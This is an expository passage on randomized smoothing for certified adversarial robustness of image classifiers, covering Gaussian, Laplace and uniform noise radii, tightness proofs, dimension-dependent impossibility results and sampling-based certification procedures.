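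For a 90–10 vote, certifying a radius of 0.5 takes σ ≈ 0.39 with the exact bound, 0.49 with the Rényi bound and 1.28 with the PixelDP bound. The last is well above σ = 1.00, where the clean accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' classifier on CIFAR-10 had already dropped to 47%.

### Proof from the steepest possible slope

A second proof bounds how fast the vote can change as the image moves. Cohen and colleagues credit the underlying result to Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, and to Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*. Let h be any function that gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and let F(x) be the average score over noisy copies of x. Then Φ⁻¹(F(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, which means that moving x by a distance d changes Φ⁻¹(F(x)) by at most d/σ.

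To see why, pick a direction v of length 1 and let Z = v·ε/σ be the noise in that direction, measured in standard deviations. The slope of F in the direction v is

E[Z · h(x + ε)] / σ.

Suppose F(x) = p, so the scores average p. The expectation is largest when h gives a score of 1 to the noisy copies with the highest Z and 0 to the rest, so the copies that score 1 again form a half-space. The expectation is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian. The slope of F at x is therefore at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. Since Φ⁻¹ has slope 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) at p, the chain rule bounds the slope of Φ⁻¹(F(x)) by the product of these two quantities, which is 1/σ because the density cancels.

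The theorem follows from setting h to 1 where f returns a given class and 0 elsewhere. An attack of length ‖δ‖ can lower Φ⁻¹ of the top class's share by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹ of a rival's share by at most the same amount, so the two shares cannot become equal before ‖δ‖ reaches R.

This proof also explains why the formula uses Φ⁻¹, which rescales the vote share so that its steepest possible slope is the same everywhere. Before rescaling, the steepest possible slope is about 0.40/σ when the share is 50%, 0.18/σ at 90% and 0.03/σ at 99%. A large share can therefore only fall slowly at first, and a 90% share takes a distance of at least 1.28σ to fall to 50%. A proof that assumed a slope of 0.40/σ throughout would guarantee only 1.00σ.

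For ordinary votes, the two proofs establish the same inequality. The slope version applies directly to scores, however, so the defender can average the network's confidence in each class, as in PixelDP, instead of counting votes. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, call this soft smoothing and state the theorem for it. (The half-space proof can be stretched to cover it by treating a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of a vote.)

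Soft and hard smoothing can give quite different radii with the same network. Suppose a network gives "horse" a score of 0.99 on 60% of the noisy copies, and on the rest gives "deer" 0.51 and "horse" 0.49. "Horse" gets 60% of the votes but an average score of 0.79, so its certified radius is 0.25σ with votes and 0.81σ with scores. If a network instead gives "horse" 0.6 on every copy, votes give the larger radius, because the vote is unanimous but the average score is only 0.6.

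Limits on the scores can enlarge the radius further. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) extends the slope argument to scores confined to a smaller range. Suppose that the score of the top class can never exceed 0.9 on any image, and that its average over noisy copies is 0.85. Dividing the scores by 0.9 and applying the Lipschitz result gives a radius of

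σ · (Φ⁻¹(0.85/0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.5/0.9)) ≈ 1.45σ,

compared with 1.04σ if scores can reach 1. The cap rules out the worst case, a half-space on which the score is exactly 1. It has to hold for every possible image, so the defender must build it into the network and cannot simply observe it in a sample.

### Two meanings of "tight"

Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. If δ is longer than R, and p_A + p_B is at most 1, some base classifier with exactly those vote shares has a smoothed version that gives a different answer at x + δ. The half-space proof constructs this base classifier, which returns c_A on the near side of one flat boundary, c_B beyond a second, parallel boundary, and other classes in the strip between them. The construction works for every direction of δ, so the region where the vote shares guarantee the answer is exactly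 a ball around x.

The certified radius describes the worst case among all classifiers with a given vote. The network in use may be robust only up to that radius, or far beyond it.

**A flat boundary.** For a linear classifier with two classes, the certificate is exact. Let d be the distance from x to the boundary. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so most noisy copies fall on the same side as x, and smoothing changes none of the classifier's answers. The winning side gets a share of p_A = Φ(d/σ), and the certified radius is

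σΦ⁻¹(Φ(d/σ)) = d.

When the decision boundary is flat, the certified radius does not depend on σ, because Φ⁻¹(p_A) shrinks in proportion as σ grows. If the boundary is 0.5 away, σ = 0.25 produces a 97.7% majority and σ = 1 produces a 69% majority, and both give a certified radius of 0.5. Raising σ enlarges the radius only where the majority stays larger than it would with a flat boundary.

Cohen and colleagues also constructed a classifier whose smoothed version has a very small certified radius even though no attack on it can succeed. The base classifier takes a single number as input and returns class −1 between −t and t and class 1 everywhere else. The noise has σ = 1. With t = 0.668, 49.6% of the noisy copies of the input 0 fall in the interval, so class 1 wins with 50.4% and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.504) ≈ 0.01. The interval contains the most noisy copies when the noise is centred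 on it, so class −1 gets an even smaller share of the vote at any other input, such as 32% at the input 1. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 1 everywhere, and its true robust radius is infinite. Raising t towards the value where the vote at 0 is tied makes the certified radius there arbitrarily small.

The certificate is tiny because a flat boundary at a distance of 0.01 would also give a 50.4% vote share, and the share alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

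To find out where neural networks fall between these extremes, Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each image that the classifier labelled correctly with a certified radius R, they searched for an adversarial perturbation somewhat larger than R. They followed the gradient, averaged over fresh draws of noise, and found such a perturbation within 1.5R for 17% of images and within 2R for 53%.

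For about half of the images, the certified radius was at least half the true one. For the other half, it is unclear whether the classifier was more robust or the attack missed an adversarial example. Part of the gap between the two radii comes from sampling, because R is computed from a conservative estimate of p_A. Even so, the result leaves much less room for improvement than PixelDP did.

### Certificates that use more than the vote share

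Measuring how steeply the vote share changes at x can rule out the half-space. For a given vote share, a half-space produces the steepest possible slope, so a gentler slope proves that the base classifier is not a half-space. In the interval example, the slope at 0 is zero.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the largest radius that follows from the vote share and the length of its gradient together. The worst classifier is now a slab. It returns the top class between two parallel boundaries, one on the side the attack moves towards and one on the opposite side. Let a be the share of noisy copies beyond the far boundary. The measured gradient determines a through the equation

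φ(Φ⁻¹(a + p_A)) − φ(Φ⁻¹(a)) = σ‖∇p_A‖,

and after an attack of length ρ the top class still has at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a + p_A) − ρ/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − ρ/σ)

of the votes. Setting this to one half and solving for ρ gives the radius. When the gradient is as steep as possible, a is zero, the far boundary disappears and the ordinary radius returns. When the gradient is zero, x lies exactly in the middle of the slab, and the gain is greatest:

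| p_A | Radius from p_A alone | Radius if the gradient is also zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |

These are upper limits on the benefit, and they are modest for confident votes. A zero gradient only guarantees that the dangerous images are split between two opposite sides of x, not that they are spread evenly in thousands of directions, where they would do little harm. An attacker can then exploit roughly half of the original dissenting votes, so knowing that the gradient is zero at p_A = 0.6 is worth a little less than raising p_A to 0.8. In the interval example, the zero gradient raises the certified radius from 0.01 to about 0.14, but the radius remains far from infinite.

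Levine and colleagues call the small gain a "fundamental negative result" because their bound is exact. Smoothing limits the curvature of every smoothed score as well as its slope, so some functions satisfy the Lipschitz condition but cannot be produced by smoothing any base classifier.

Measuring the gradient also takes a lot of computation. The number of noisy copies their method needs grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, and their experiment on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels used 100 million. They devised a variant of the noise that avoids this growth, but it improved the certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet only marginally. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, the ordinary certificates left little room for improvement, because the certified discs of the two classes already nearly touched along much of the boundary. The gradient helped mostly at points that the other class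 surrounded on several sides.

Votes at a second noise level give different information. In the interval example, doubling σ to 2 raises the share of class 1 at the input 0 from 50.4% to 74%, because more of the noise lands outside the interval. With a flat boundary at a distance of 0.01, the share would be about 50.2%. The second vote therefore rules out the flat-boundary classifier, which had kept the certificate small. However, the defender has to classify extra noisy copies and find the worst classifier consistent with both votes. That classifier is no longer a simple half-space.

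### Discarding some of the noisy copies

A defender might also try to raise p_A by discarding noisy copies that don't make sense as inputs for the task or that the network classifies with low confidence. The top class then usually gets a larger share of the remaining votes, and the formula appears to give a larger radius.

In September 2026, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar showed in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that using the share of retained votes in the radius formula can produce false certificates. The Neyman–Pearson argument limits how fast the probability of a fixed set of noisy images can change. The share of retained votes is a ratio of two such probabilities, and an attack can change the denominator as well as the numerator. If a system discards 90% of the noisy copies and one class gets 90% of the remaining votes, the formula uses 0.9, even though only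 9% of all the copies were kept and voted for that class.

Their simplest counterexample has a single number as its input and σ = 1. The system keeps only the noisy copies on which the network's confidence exceeds 90%, which are those below −1 or above 1. The network gives one label to the left tail and another to the right. At the input −0.1, the left label gets 57.6% of the retained votes, so the formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives a radius of 0.19. But the tails are symmetric about 0, so the prediction changes there, only 0.1 away, and an attacker can defeat the "certified" prediction by moving the input to 0.01.

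If noisy copies outside a certain set are discarded, the ordinary formula remains valid for the retained votes if the set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Images whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1 form such a set. Convexity permits the use of the retained vote share in the formula, but it does not enlarge the radius for a given share. The formula also holds if noisy copies are moved back into the legal range instead of discarded, because that step counts as part of the base classifier.

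For other sets, Khilji and colleagues count discarded copies in the total. In the counterexample, the left label has 18.4% of all copies and the right label 13.6%, and the full formula gives

½ · (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = 0.1,

the exact distance to the boundary. The price is that every discarded copy now weakens the certificate. They also derived a bound based on Rényi divergence that can use the retained shares directly, provided that the spread of the retained noise stays under control wherever the attacker might move the image.

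AuditVotes, a smoothing method with code released in 2026, makes this error. It drops noisy copies on which the network's confidence is below 90% and applies the Gaussian formula to the rest. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, this calculation gives 60.1% of test images as correct and robust at radius 0.5, while the valid calculation for the same filtered classifier gives 32.0%. Khilji and colleagues searched near each of 128 images, chosen without looking at the model's output, and found 12 whose predicted label changed within the claimed radius.

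Filtering did not help even with correct certificates. Ordinary smoothing, which keeps every vote, certified 39.2% of images at radius 0.5 with the same network. A separate test on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set in the style of CIFAR-10, used a filter chosen to suit the Rényi bound. That bound certified 381 images at radius 0.5, compared with 529 without a filter. In a comparison of nine confidence thresholds for the AuditVotes model on development data, discarding nothing worked best.

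## Laplace noise, other norms and the limit set by dimension

Gaussian noise certifies robustness to ℓ2 perturbations, while Laplace and uniform noise both give simple, exact guarantees against ℓ1 perturbations, which include large changes to a few colour values. Guarantees against ℓ∞ perturbations, which can alter every value slightly, shrink as images get larger, and three theorems from 2020 show that a better choice of noise can help only a little.

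### Laplace noise

Let b be the scale of the Laplace noise, so that σ = b√2. Moving the centre of the noise by δ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(‖δ‖₁/b), which is the fact behind PixelDP's Laplace certificate. The same fact also yields a larger radius. Give each noisy copy a score of 0 if the base classifier returns the top class, 2 if it returns the runner-up, and 1 if it returns anything else. The average score is

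(1 − p_A − p_B) + 2p_B = 1 − p_A + p_B,

and the top class leads exactly as long as this average is below 1. Since no score is negative, an attack can multiply the average by at most e^(‖δ‖₁/b). The answer therefore stays the same for every δ with ‖δ‖₁ < R, where

R = −b ln(1 − p_A + p_B).

Li and colleagues derived this formula by letting the order of the Rényi divergence go to infinity. For a 90–10 vote it gives 1.61b, or 1.14σ, while PixelDP's condition gives only 1.10b. At a distance of 1.10b, the density can change by a factor of 3, so PixelDP's condition allows for the winner falling to 30% while its rival rises to 30%, which cannot happen in a two-class vote.

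With two classes, this is the largest radius that follows from the vote shares, a result that Li and colleagues credit to Teng and colleagues. The worst base classifier depends on a single colour value and changes its answer when noise raises that value by more than 1.61b, which happens on 10% of noisy copies. An attacker who raises the value by 1.61b centres the noise on the threshold, which ties the vote. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also gives the worst case at shorter distances. After an attack of ℓ1 size r, the top class keeps at least 1 − e^(r/b)(1 − p_A) of the votes, provided that this is at least half. A 90% share, for example, falls to about 73% at worst after an attack of size b.

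### Uniform noise and shifted boxes

Uniform noise adds to each colour value a random number between −a and a, with every number in that range equally likely, so σ = a/√3. The noisy copies fill a box with sides of length 2a, centred on the image, and an attack shifts the box. Inside the overlap of the old and new boxes the density is the same, so votes can change only outside it. The overlap makes up a fraction

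(1 − |δ₁|/2a) × … × (1 − |δ_d|/2a)

of each box, where d is the number of colour values and no |δᵢ| exceeds 2a. The rest is at most |δ₁|/2a + … + |δ_d|/2a = ‖δ‖₁/2a, which is therefore the most that any class's share can change. With two classes, the winner stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₁ is less than

R = 2a(p_A − ½).

In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) attribute this guarantee to Lee and colleagues, who published it in 2019 without experiments. If the runner-up's share is known, the radius is a(p_A − p_B).

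*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves a rule for the ℓ1 radius that covers all three kinds of noise. If the noise is independent for each colour value and has a symmetric, log-concave density, the radius is the level that the noise on one value stays below with probability p_A. The rule is exact, and the worst attack always changes just one value. For Gaussian noise the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the same as the ℓ2 radius, because a change to a single value has the same size in both norms.

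### The three compared at equal strength

At the same σ, the rule gives these ℓ1 radii for a two-class vote:

| p_A | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.16σ | 0.35σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.14σ | 1.39σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.77σ | 1.70σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 4.39σ | 1.73σ |

The order changes because the radius depends on the middle of the noise distribution when the vote is close and on its tails when the vote is lopsided. Near p_A = ½, the radius is roughly p_A − ½ divided by the density at zero. That density is 0.29/σ for uniform noise, 0.40/σ for Gaussian noise and 0.71/σ for Laplace noise, so uniform noise gives the largest radius and Laplace noise the smallest. When the vote is nearly unanimous, the radius is the distance to the last 1% or 0.1% of the noise, which is larger for heavy-tailed distributions. Each tenfold reduction in 1 − p_A adds 1.63σ to the Laplace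 radius, while the uniform radius can never exceed a = 1.73σ. Uniform noise gives the largest radius up to a vote share of about 93%, Laplace noise above about 95%, and Gaussian noise in the narrow band between them.

For close votes, Yang and colleagues also found the best shape among a much wider range of distributions. When an attack slightly shifts a solid region of noisy images, the volume that moves outside the old region equals the length of the shift times the area of the region's shadow in that direction. Sliding a unit square sideways by a small distance t uncovers an area of t, or 1.41t if the square stands on one corner. The worst ℓ1 attacks move along a single axis, so the best region is a cube, which has the smallest shadows along the axes. For ℓ2 attacks, the best region is a ball. These shapes are called Wulff crystals, after the physicist who proposed them in 1901 to explain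 how crystals minimize surface energy.

The ℓ1 result is surprising because the regions of equal density under Laplace noise have the same diamond shape as the ℓ1 ball. Matching the shape of the noise to the norm works for ℓ2, but under ℓ1 it gives the wrong shape when the vote is close.

### ℓ1 certificates on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues trained networks on many noise levels and reported the best certified accuracy at each radius. Levine and Feizi repeated the experiment and compared uniform noise with a variant of their own, splitting noise. The results on CIFAR-10, for networks trained simply on noisy images, were:

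| ℓ1 radius | Laplace, certified | Uniform, certified | Splitting, certified | Splitting, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 70% | 72% | 82% |
| 1 | 39% | 59% | 63% | 78% |
| 2 | 16% | 43% | 51% | 68% |
| 3 | 7% | 27% | 43% | 65% |
| 4 | 3% | 18% | 34% | 65% |

Within an ℓ1 radius of 4, an attacker can change four colour values across their full range, or about a third of all the values by one step on the 0–255 scale. Li and colleagues' training method, which penalizes a model for responding differently to clean and noisy copies of an image, raised certified accuracy at this radius to 28% for uniform noise and 36% for splitting noise.

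The radius formulas explain only part of uniform noise's advantage, because strong uniform noise also leaves images easier to classify. When a is greater than ½, every original value is equally likely to produce a noisy value between 1 − a and a, so a noisy value in that range carries no information about the original. At σ = 1.0, 71% of noisy values fall in that range, and the rest narrow down what the original could have been. A network can learn to ignore the uninformative values and use the others. Levine and Feizi measured 78.7% clean accuracy with uniform noise at σ = 1.0, compared with the 47% that Cohen and colleagues obtained with Gaussian noise of the same strength, although differences in training may account for some of the gap.

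Splitting noise makes the uninformative values easier to recognize. When a is at least ½, Levine and Feizi draw a random threshold s between 0 and 2a for each colour value. If s is below 1, it splits the range from 0 to 1 in two, and they replace the colour value with the midpoint of the part it falls in. If s is above 1, they replace the colour value with 0.5. An attack on one value changes its replacement only if s lies between the old value and the new one, which has probability |δᵢ|/2a. These probabilities add up to ‖δ‖₁/2a, so the guarantee is the same as for uniform noise.

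The sum is a valid upper limit even when the thresholds depend on one another, so Levine and Feizi use one random number for the whole image and obtain each threshold by adding a fixed offset, wrapping around at 2a. Colour values in image files come in steps of 1/255, so only 255 × 2a settings of that number make any difference. A program can try them all, which makes the vote shares exact. At σ = 3.5 this takes about 3,100 runs of the network and 0.41 seconds per image, compared with 100,000 runs and 13.44 seconds for sampled uniform noise.

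This shortcut does not work with ordinary uniform noise. Suppose two colour values receive identical noise and the classifier checks whether the first exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The noise cancels out of the difference, so moving from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), an ℓ1 distance of 0.4, flips every vote. Independent noise with a = ½ would limit the change in vote share to 40 percentage points.

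*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher ℓ1 figures, including 76.1% certified accuracy at radius 3 on CIFAR-10. The method approximates the network as linear around each image, so its certificates depend on how accurate that approximation is, whereas the guarantees for Laplace, uniform and splitting noise hold for any network.

### When every value can change

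If each of d colour values changes by r, the perturbation has ℓ2 length r√d. A Gaussian certificate with ℓ2 radius R therefore covers ℓ∞ changes of up to R/√d. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, protection against changes of 8/255 requires R = 1.74. This radius requires σ ≈ 0.75 if the top class has 99% of the votes and σ ≈ 1.36 if it has 90%. ImageNet classifiers typically use images with 150,528 values, so the same protection requires R = 12.2, with σ ≈ 5.2 at 99% of the votes and σ ≈ 9.5 at 90%.

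Gaussian smoothing can certify robustness to smaller ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) combined Gaussian smoothing at σ = 0.12 with a form of adversarial training, and reached 62.6% certified accuracy at this limit and 78.8% clean accuracy. Salman and colleagues' smoothed classifier reached 60.8% certified and 82.1% clean accuracy, and the best of five other certified methods reached 54.0% and 72.0%. With noise as low as σ = 0.12, the certificate requires that no more than about one in 7,000 noisy copies of an image get a different label.

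Noise drawn uniformly from the cube [−a, a]^d does far worse than Gaussian noise at certifying ℓ∞ robustness, even though the ℓ∞ ball is also a cube. Shifting the noise cube by r along every axis leaves only a fraction (1 − r/2a)^d of it overlapping the original, and this shrinks quickly when d is in the thousands. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that the certified ℓ∞ radius is always below 2a/d, or about 3.46σ/d, even if the vote is unanimous. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, this is less than a third of one step on the 0–255 scale, while a Gaussian certificate with 90% of the votes covers nearly six steps.

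The Wulff crystal for ℓ∞ is a polytope with so many faces that it is hard to sample from, but a ball approximates it to within a constant factor. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, noise with ball-shaped level sets gave stronger ℓ∞ certificates than noise with cube-shaped or diamond-shaped ones.

### Three impossibility results

All three theorems from 2020 assume that the certificate uses only vote shares and has to hold for every possible base classifier. They differ in the noise they allow and in what they conclude about ℓ∞:

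| | Noise allowed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Independent, with the same symmetric distribution for every colour value | The radius is at most a constant times σ/√d for given vote shares |
| Blum and colleagues | Any additive noise, with the same distribution for every image | For a fixed radius, the noise on at least 99% of values must grow as √d |
| Yang and colleagues | Any noise, even with a distribution that changes from image to image | For close votes, the radius is at most a constant divided by √d, if distant images stay distinguishable |

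Kumar and colleagues proved their limit with a base classifier that sums all the colour values and compares the total with a threshold. Raising each value by r raises the total by rd, while independent noise gives the total a standard deviation of only σ√d, so the attacker needs an r of the order of σ/√d. For a 90–10 vote, their general bound is 2.24σ/√d, compared with 1.28σ/√d from the Gaussian certificate, so no other noise of this type can double the radius. The possible improvement is even smaller on large images, because the sum of thousands of independent noise values is nearly Gaussian unless the tails are extremely heavy.

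A different noise shape could still help if networks classified images better under it. Kumar and colleagues retrained networks on several noise shapes and found that at equal σ the shape had almost no effect on p_A. This seems to hold only for fairly weak noise, because at σ = 1.0 networks classified images much better under uniform noise.

For a smoothed classifier to be robust whatever the base classifier, no base classifier may distinguish the noise from a shifted copy of it too reliably. Blum and colleagues started from this fact, which means that the noise must spread over a distance comparable to the length of any allowed shift, along the direction of that shift. They constructed at least d/2 perpendicular attacks, each of which changes no value by more than r but has an ℓ2 length of at least r√(d/2). Because the noise must spread out along all of these directions at once, its total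 size grows in proportion to d and its size per value in proportion to √d.

The theorem establishes how fast the required noise grows with dimension, but it gives only a weak bound for CIFAR-10. With its constant of 1/800, which Blum and colleagues did not try to optimize, certifying a radius of 8/255 at a vote gap of 80 points requires typical noise of only 0.034 per value, about a fortieth of what the Gaussian certificate needs. Yang and colleagues also pointed out that a lower bound on noise is only indirect evidence of lost accuracy. Levine and Feizi's results support this point, since a network still classified 53% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under uniform noise at σ = 3.5.

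**Keeping images distinguishable.** Yang and colleagues prove a limit on the radius r that takes accuracy into account. Their theorem places two requirements on smoothing. If a class has at least ½ + s of the votes at an image, it must keep at least half of them everywhere within distance r. For any two images at least 1 apart, some base classifier's vote shares must differ by at least t. Smoothing turns each image into a distribution of noisy images, and together the two requirements force this map to preserve distances approximately. A classical result about the geometry of normed spaces limits how well any such map can preserve ℓ∞ distances, so r is at most a constant divided by √d whenever s is less than a certain fraction of t. For ℓ1 and ℓ2, the same theorem limits r to a constant that does not depend on d, so the radius need not shrink as images get larger, but it cannot grow indefinitely.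 Gaussian noise achieves the best possible dependence on d for all three norms.

For photographs, the accuracy requirement is stricter than Yang and colleagues suggest when they call it "very mild" because any base classifier may distinguish the two images. Two images that differ in a single colour value, 0 in one and 1 in the other, are 1 apart in ℓ∞, but a good classifier doesn't need to distinguish them.

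*Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also concluded that Gaussian noise is appropriate for ℓ∞, although Yang and colleagues object that its notion of robustness implies nothing about ordinary certificates. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound by Wu and colleagues that appears to extend the problem to ℓ2. The bound limits the ℓ2 radius to 5/√d times the radius of a ball containing roughly a fraction p_A of the noise. With Gaussian noise, however, that ball has a radius of about σ√d, so the dimension cancels and the limit is about 5σ.

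### Do larger images tolerate more noise?

If σ could grow with √d without hiding the picture, the ℓ∞ radius would not have to shrink as d grows. Cohen and colleagues' argument about averaging blocks of pixels implies that σ can grow this way when an image is enlarged. This is consistent with the theorems because noise that strong leaves the object in the picture recognizable but makes a change to a single pixel undetectable, which violates Yang and colleagues' accuracy requirement.

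Experiments support the argument when the task stays the same. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side, raised σ in proportion from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and found similar curves of certified ℓ∞ accuracy at all three sizes. Enlarging an image adds no detail, so this mainly confirms the arithmetic. Kumar and colleagues ran a more informative test by shrinking the images to 16 and 8 pixels a side and training a separate network at each size. With σ fixed at 0.12, larger images produced more lopsided votes, enough to outweigh the dimension factor even in ℓp norms with p > 2.

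The benefit largely disappears when moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. An ImageNet input has 49 times as many colour values, but at σ = 0.25 Kumar and colleagues found that the typical certified ℓ2 radius was not substantially larger. The ℓ∞ radius was therefore nearly seven times smaller. They explained that people generally use high-resolution images for tasks that need the extra detail, so the additional pixels are not just redundant copies. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has only 10, so it is hard to say how much of the result is due to resolution.

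### Relaxing the premises

Some recent methods do not use fixed, additive noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level vary between images while keeping it constant within regions of the input space. The theorems of Blum and Kumar and their colleagues therefore do not apply to it, but Yang and colleagues' theorem does, because it allows the noise to vary arbitrarily. Discarding noisy copies that fall outside the legal range of pixel values also makes the noise non-additive, but by Khilji and colleagues' result for convex sets the radius formula is unchanged, so converting to ℓ∞ still means dividing the radius by √d. Levine and Feizi left open whether their non-additive noise could be extended to norms other than ℓ1.

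Blum and colleagues suggested reducing the dimension before adding noise, for example by keeping only an image's principal components, the directions in which images vary most. This would remove noise from the discarded directions but would not necessarily shorten the adversarial perturbation. For example, raising every colour value by r is a change of ℓ2 length r√d, and any projection that preserves overall brightness preserves that length.

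A certificate can also avoid the limits in all three theorems by using more than the vote shares. Yang and colleagues mention a method that measures many additional statistics of the base classifier but takes about 100 times as much computation. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) computes a radius that also accounts for how quickly the classifier's output can change near the image. This calculation requires knowledge of the particular network, so it loses some of the generality that let smoothing scale to large models. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) still described the standard certificate as a function of the vote share alone, the setting in which the limits on ℓ∞ apply.

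## Certificates estimated from samples

The radius formulas assume the vote shares are known, but for a neural network a program can only estimate them. Computing p_A exactly would require measuring how much of the noise lands in the region of images where the base classifier f gives the top answer. For CIFAR-10 that region lies in 3,072 dimensions, and no usable formula describes its shape. A grid with just two points per colour value would need 2^3072 points. Sampling noisy copies is feasible because the error of the estimate depends on the number of copies, not the number of pixels.

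### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Cohen and colleagues gave two procedures for this. PREDICT estimates the smoothed classifier's answer:

1. Run f on n noisy copies and count the votes for each class.
2. Take the two highest counts, and compute the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each of those votes, would split at least as unevenly.
3. If that probability is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

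With 100 copies, two classes and α = 0.001, PREDICT returns the leading class only if it gets at least 67 votes. For any network, the chance that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

CERTIFY also returns a radius:

1. Run f on n₀ noisy copies and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Run f on n fresh copies and count the votes, k, for the guessed class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound, p_low, on that class's true share.
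4. If p_low is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low). Otherwise abstain.

Cohen and colleagues used n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. The second step needs fresh copies because the class with the most votes in a sample often has a slightly larger share there than its true share, and reusing the same votes could double the failure probability. A hundred copies are enough for the guess, since most of the votes usually go to one class. A wrong guess rarely does harm, because a class with less than half of the true vote almost never passes the fourth step.

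The bound in the third step is the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. It is the smallest share at which the probability of getting k or more votes out of n is at least α. With α = 0.001, any smaller share would produce k or more votes less than one time in a thousand.

Suppose that σ = 0.5 and f labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "horse". Then p_low is about 0.9890, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.290 = 1.145. If the true share were known to be exactly 99%, the radius would be 1.163, so sampling costs less than 2% of it. Smaller polls cost more:

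| Noisy copies | Radius if 99% of votes agree | Radius if all votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.35σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 1.98σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 2.21σ | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 2.29σ | 3.81σ |
| No sampling error | 2.33σ | unlimited |

### The ceiling on the radius

The last column follows from a short calculation. A class with a true share of p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound after a unanimous vote is therefore the p that solves pⁿ = α, which is α^(1/n), and the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

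R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

When f gives all n noisy copies the same label, the lower confidence bound on that label's probability is close to 1 − 6.9/n for α = 0.001. Even if f gives the same label to every possible image, 100,000 copies cannot rule out that 0.007% of noisy copies would get a different label, and the certified radius must be calculated as if those copies were in the worst possible place. The radius grows very slowly with n, so certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 copies that all get the same label, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

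Graphs of certified accuracy therefore slope down gently and then fall straight to zero. At σ = 0.12, the largest radius that can be certified on CIFAR-10 is 0.46, so the classifier that Cohen and colleagues certified on 60% of images at radius 0.25 has a certified accuracy of zero at 0.5. This drop results from the finite number of samples and is not evidence of whether attacks of that size succeed. Making α, the allowed failure probability, a hundred times smaller lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.68σ.

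*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) shows that part of the drop comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower bound is never above α^(1/n), so when the true share is higher than that, the bound cannot fail and the permitted failure rate α goes unused. The paper's version draws a random number w between 0 and 1 and, after a unanimous vote, uses the bound (α/w)^(1/n). For w = ½ and 100,000 copies, this raises the maximum radius to 3.84σ, and smaller values of w raise it further, so the drop is spread over a short range of radii. In about one draw in a thousand, w falls below α, the bound reaches 1 and the formula gives an infinite radius. The procedure as a whole still fails at most 0.1% of the time, but anyone who sees such a w should not trust the resulting certificate.

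### What the failure probability covers

Before CERTIFY runs on a fixed image and network, the probability that it will return a false certificate is at most α, taken over the noise it draws. This holds because, with probability at least 1 − α, p_low is no greater than the guessed class's true share. If so, and if p_low is above one half, the guessed class is g(x), and the Gaussian theorem applies with p_low in place of p_A.

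The 0.1% limit on errors applies to all runs of CERTIFY, so a certificate it returns may be less than 99.9% likely to be true. For example, if "deer" has slightly less than half of the true vote on a two-class image, CERTIFY returns "deer" in at most 0.1% of runs, but every one of those certificates is wrong.

The guarantee applies to each image separately, not to a whole test set at once. On 10,000 images, α = 0.001 allows up to ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their results "approximate" certified accuracies, and they derived a correction. If CERTIFY gives a certified accuracy of 60% on 10,000 images, the true certified accuracy on those images is at least 59.8%, with 99.9% confidence. On the 500 ImageNet photographs they certified, the correction is about one percentage point.

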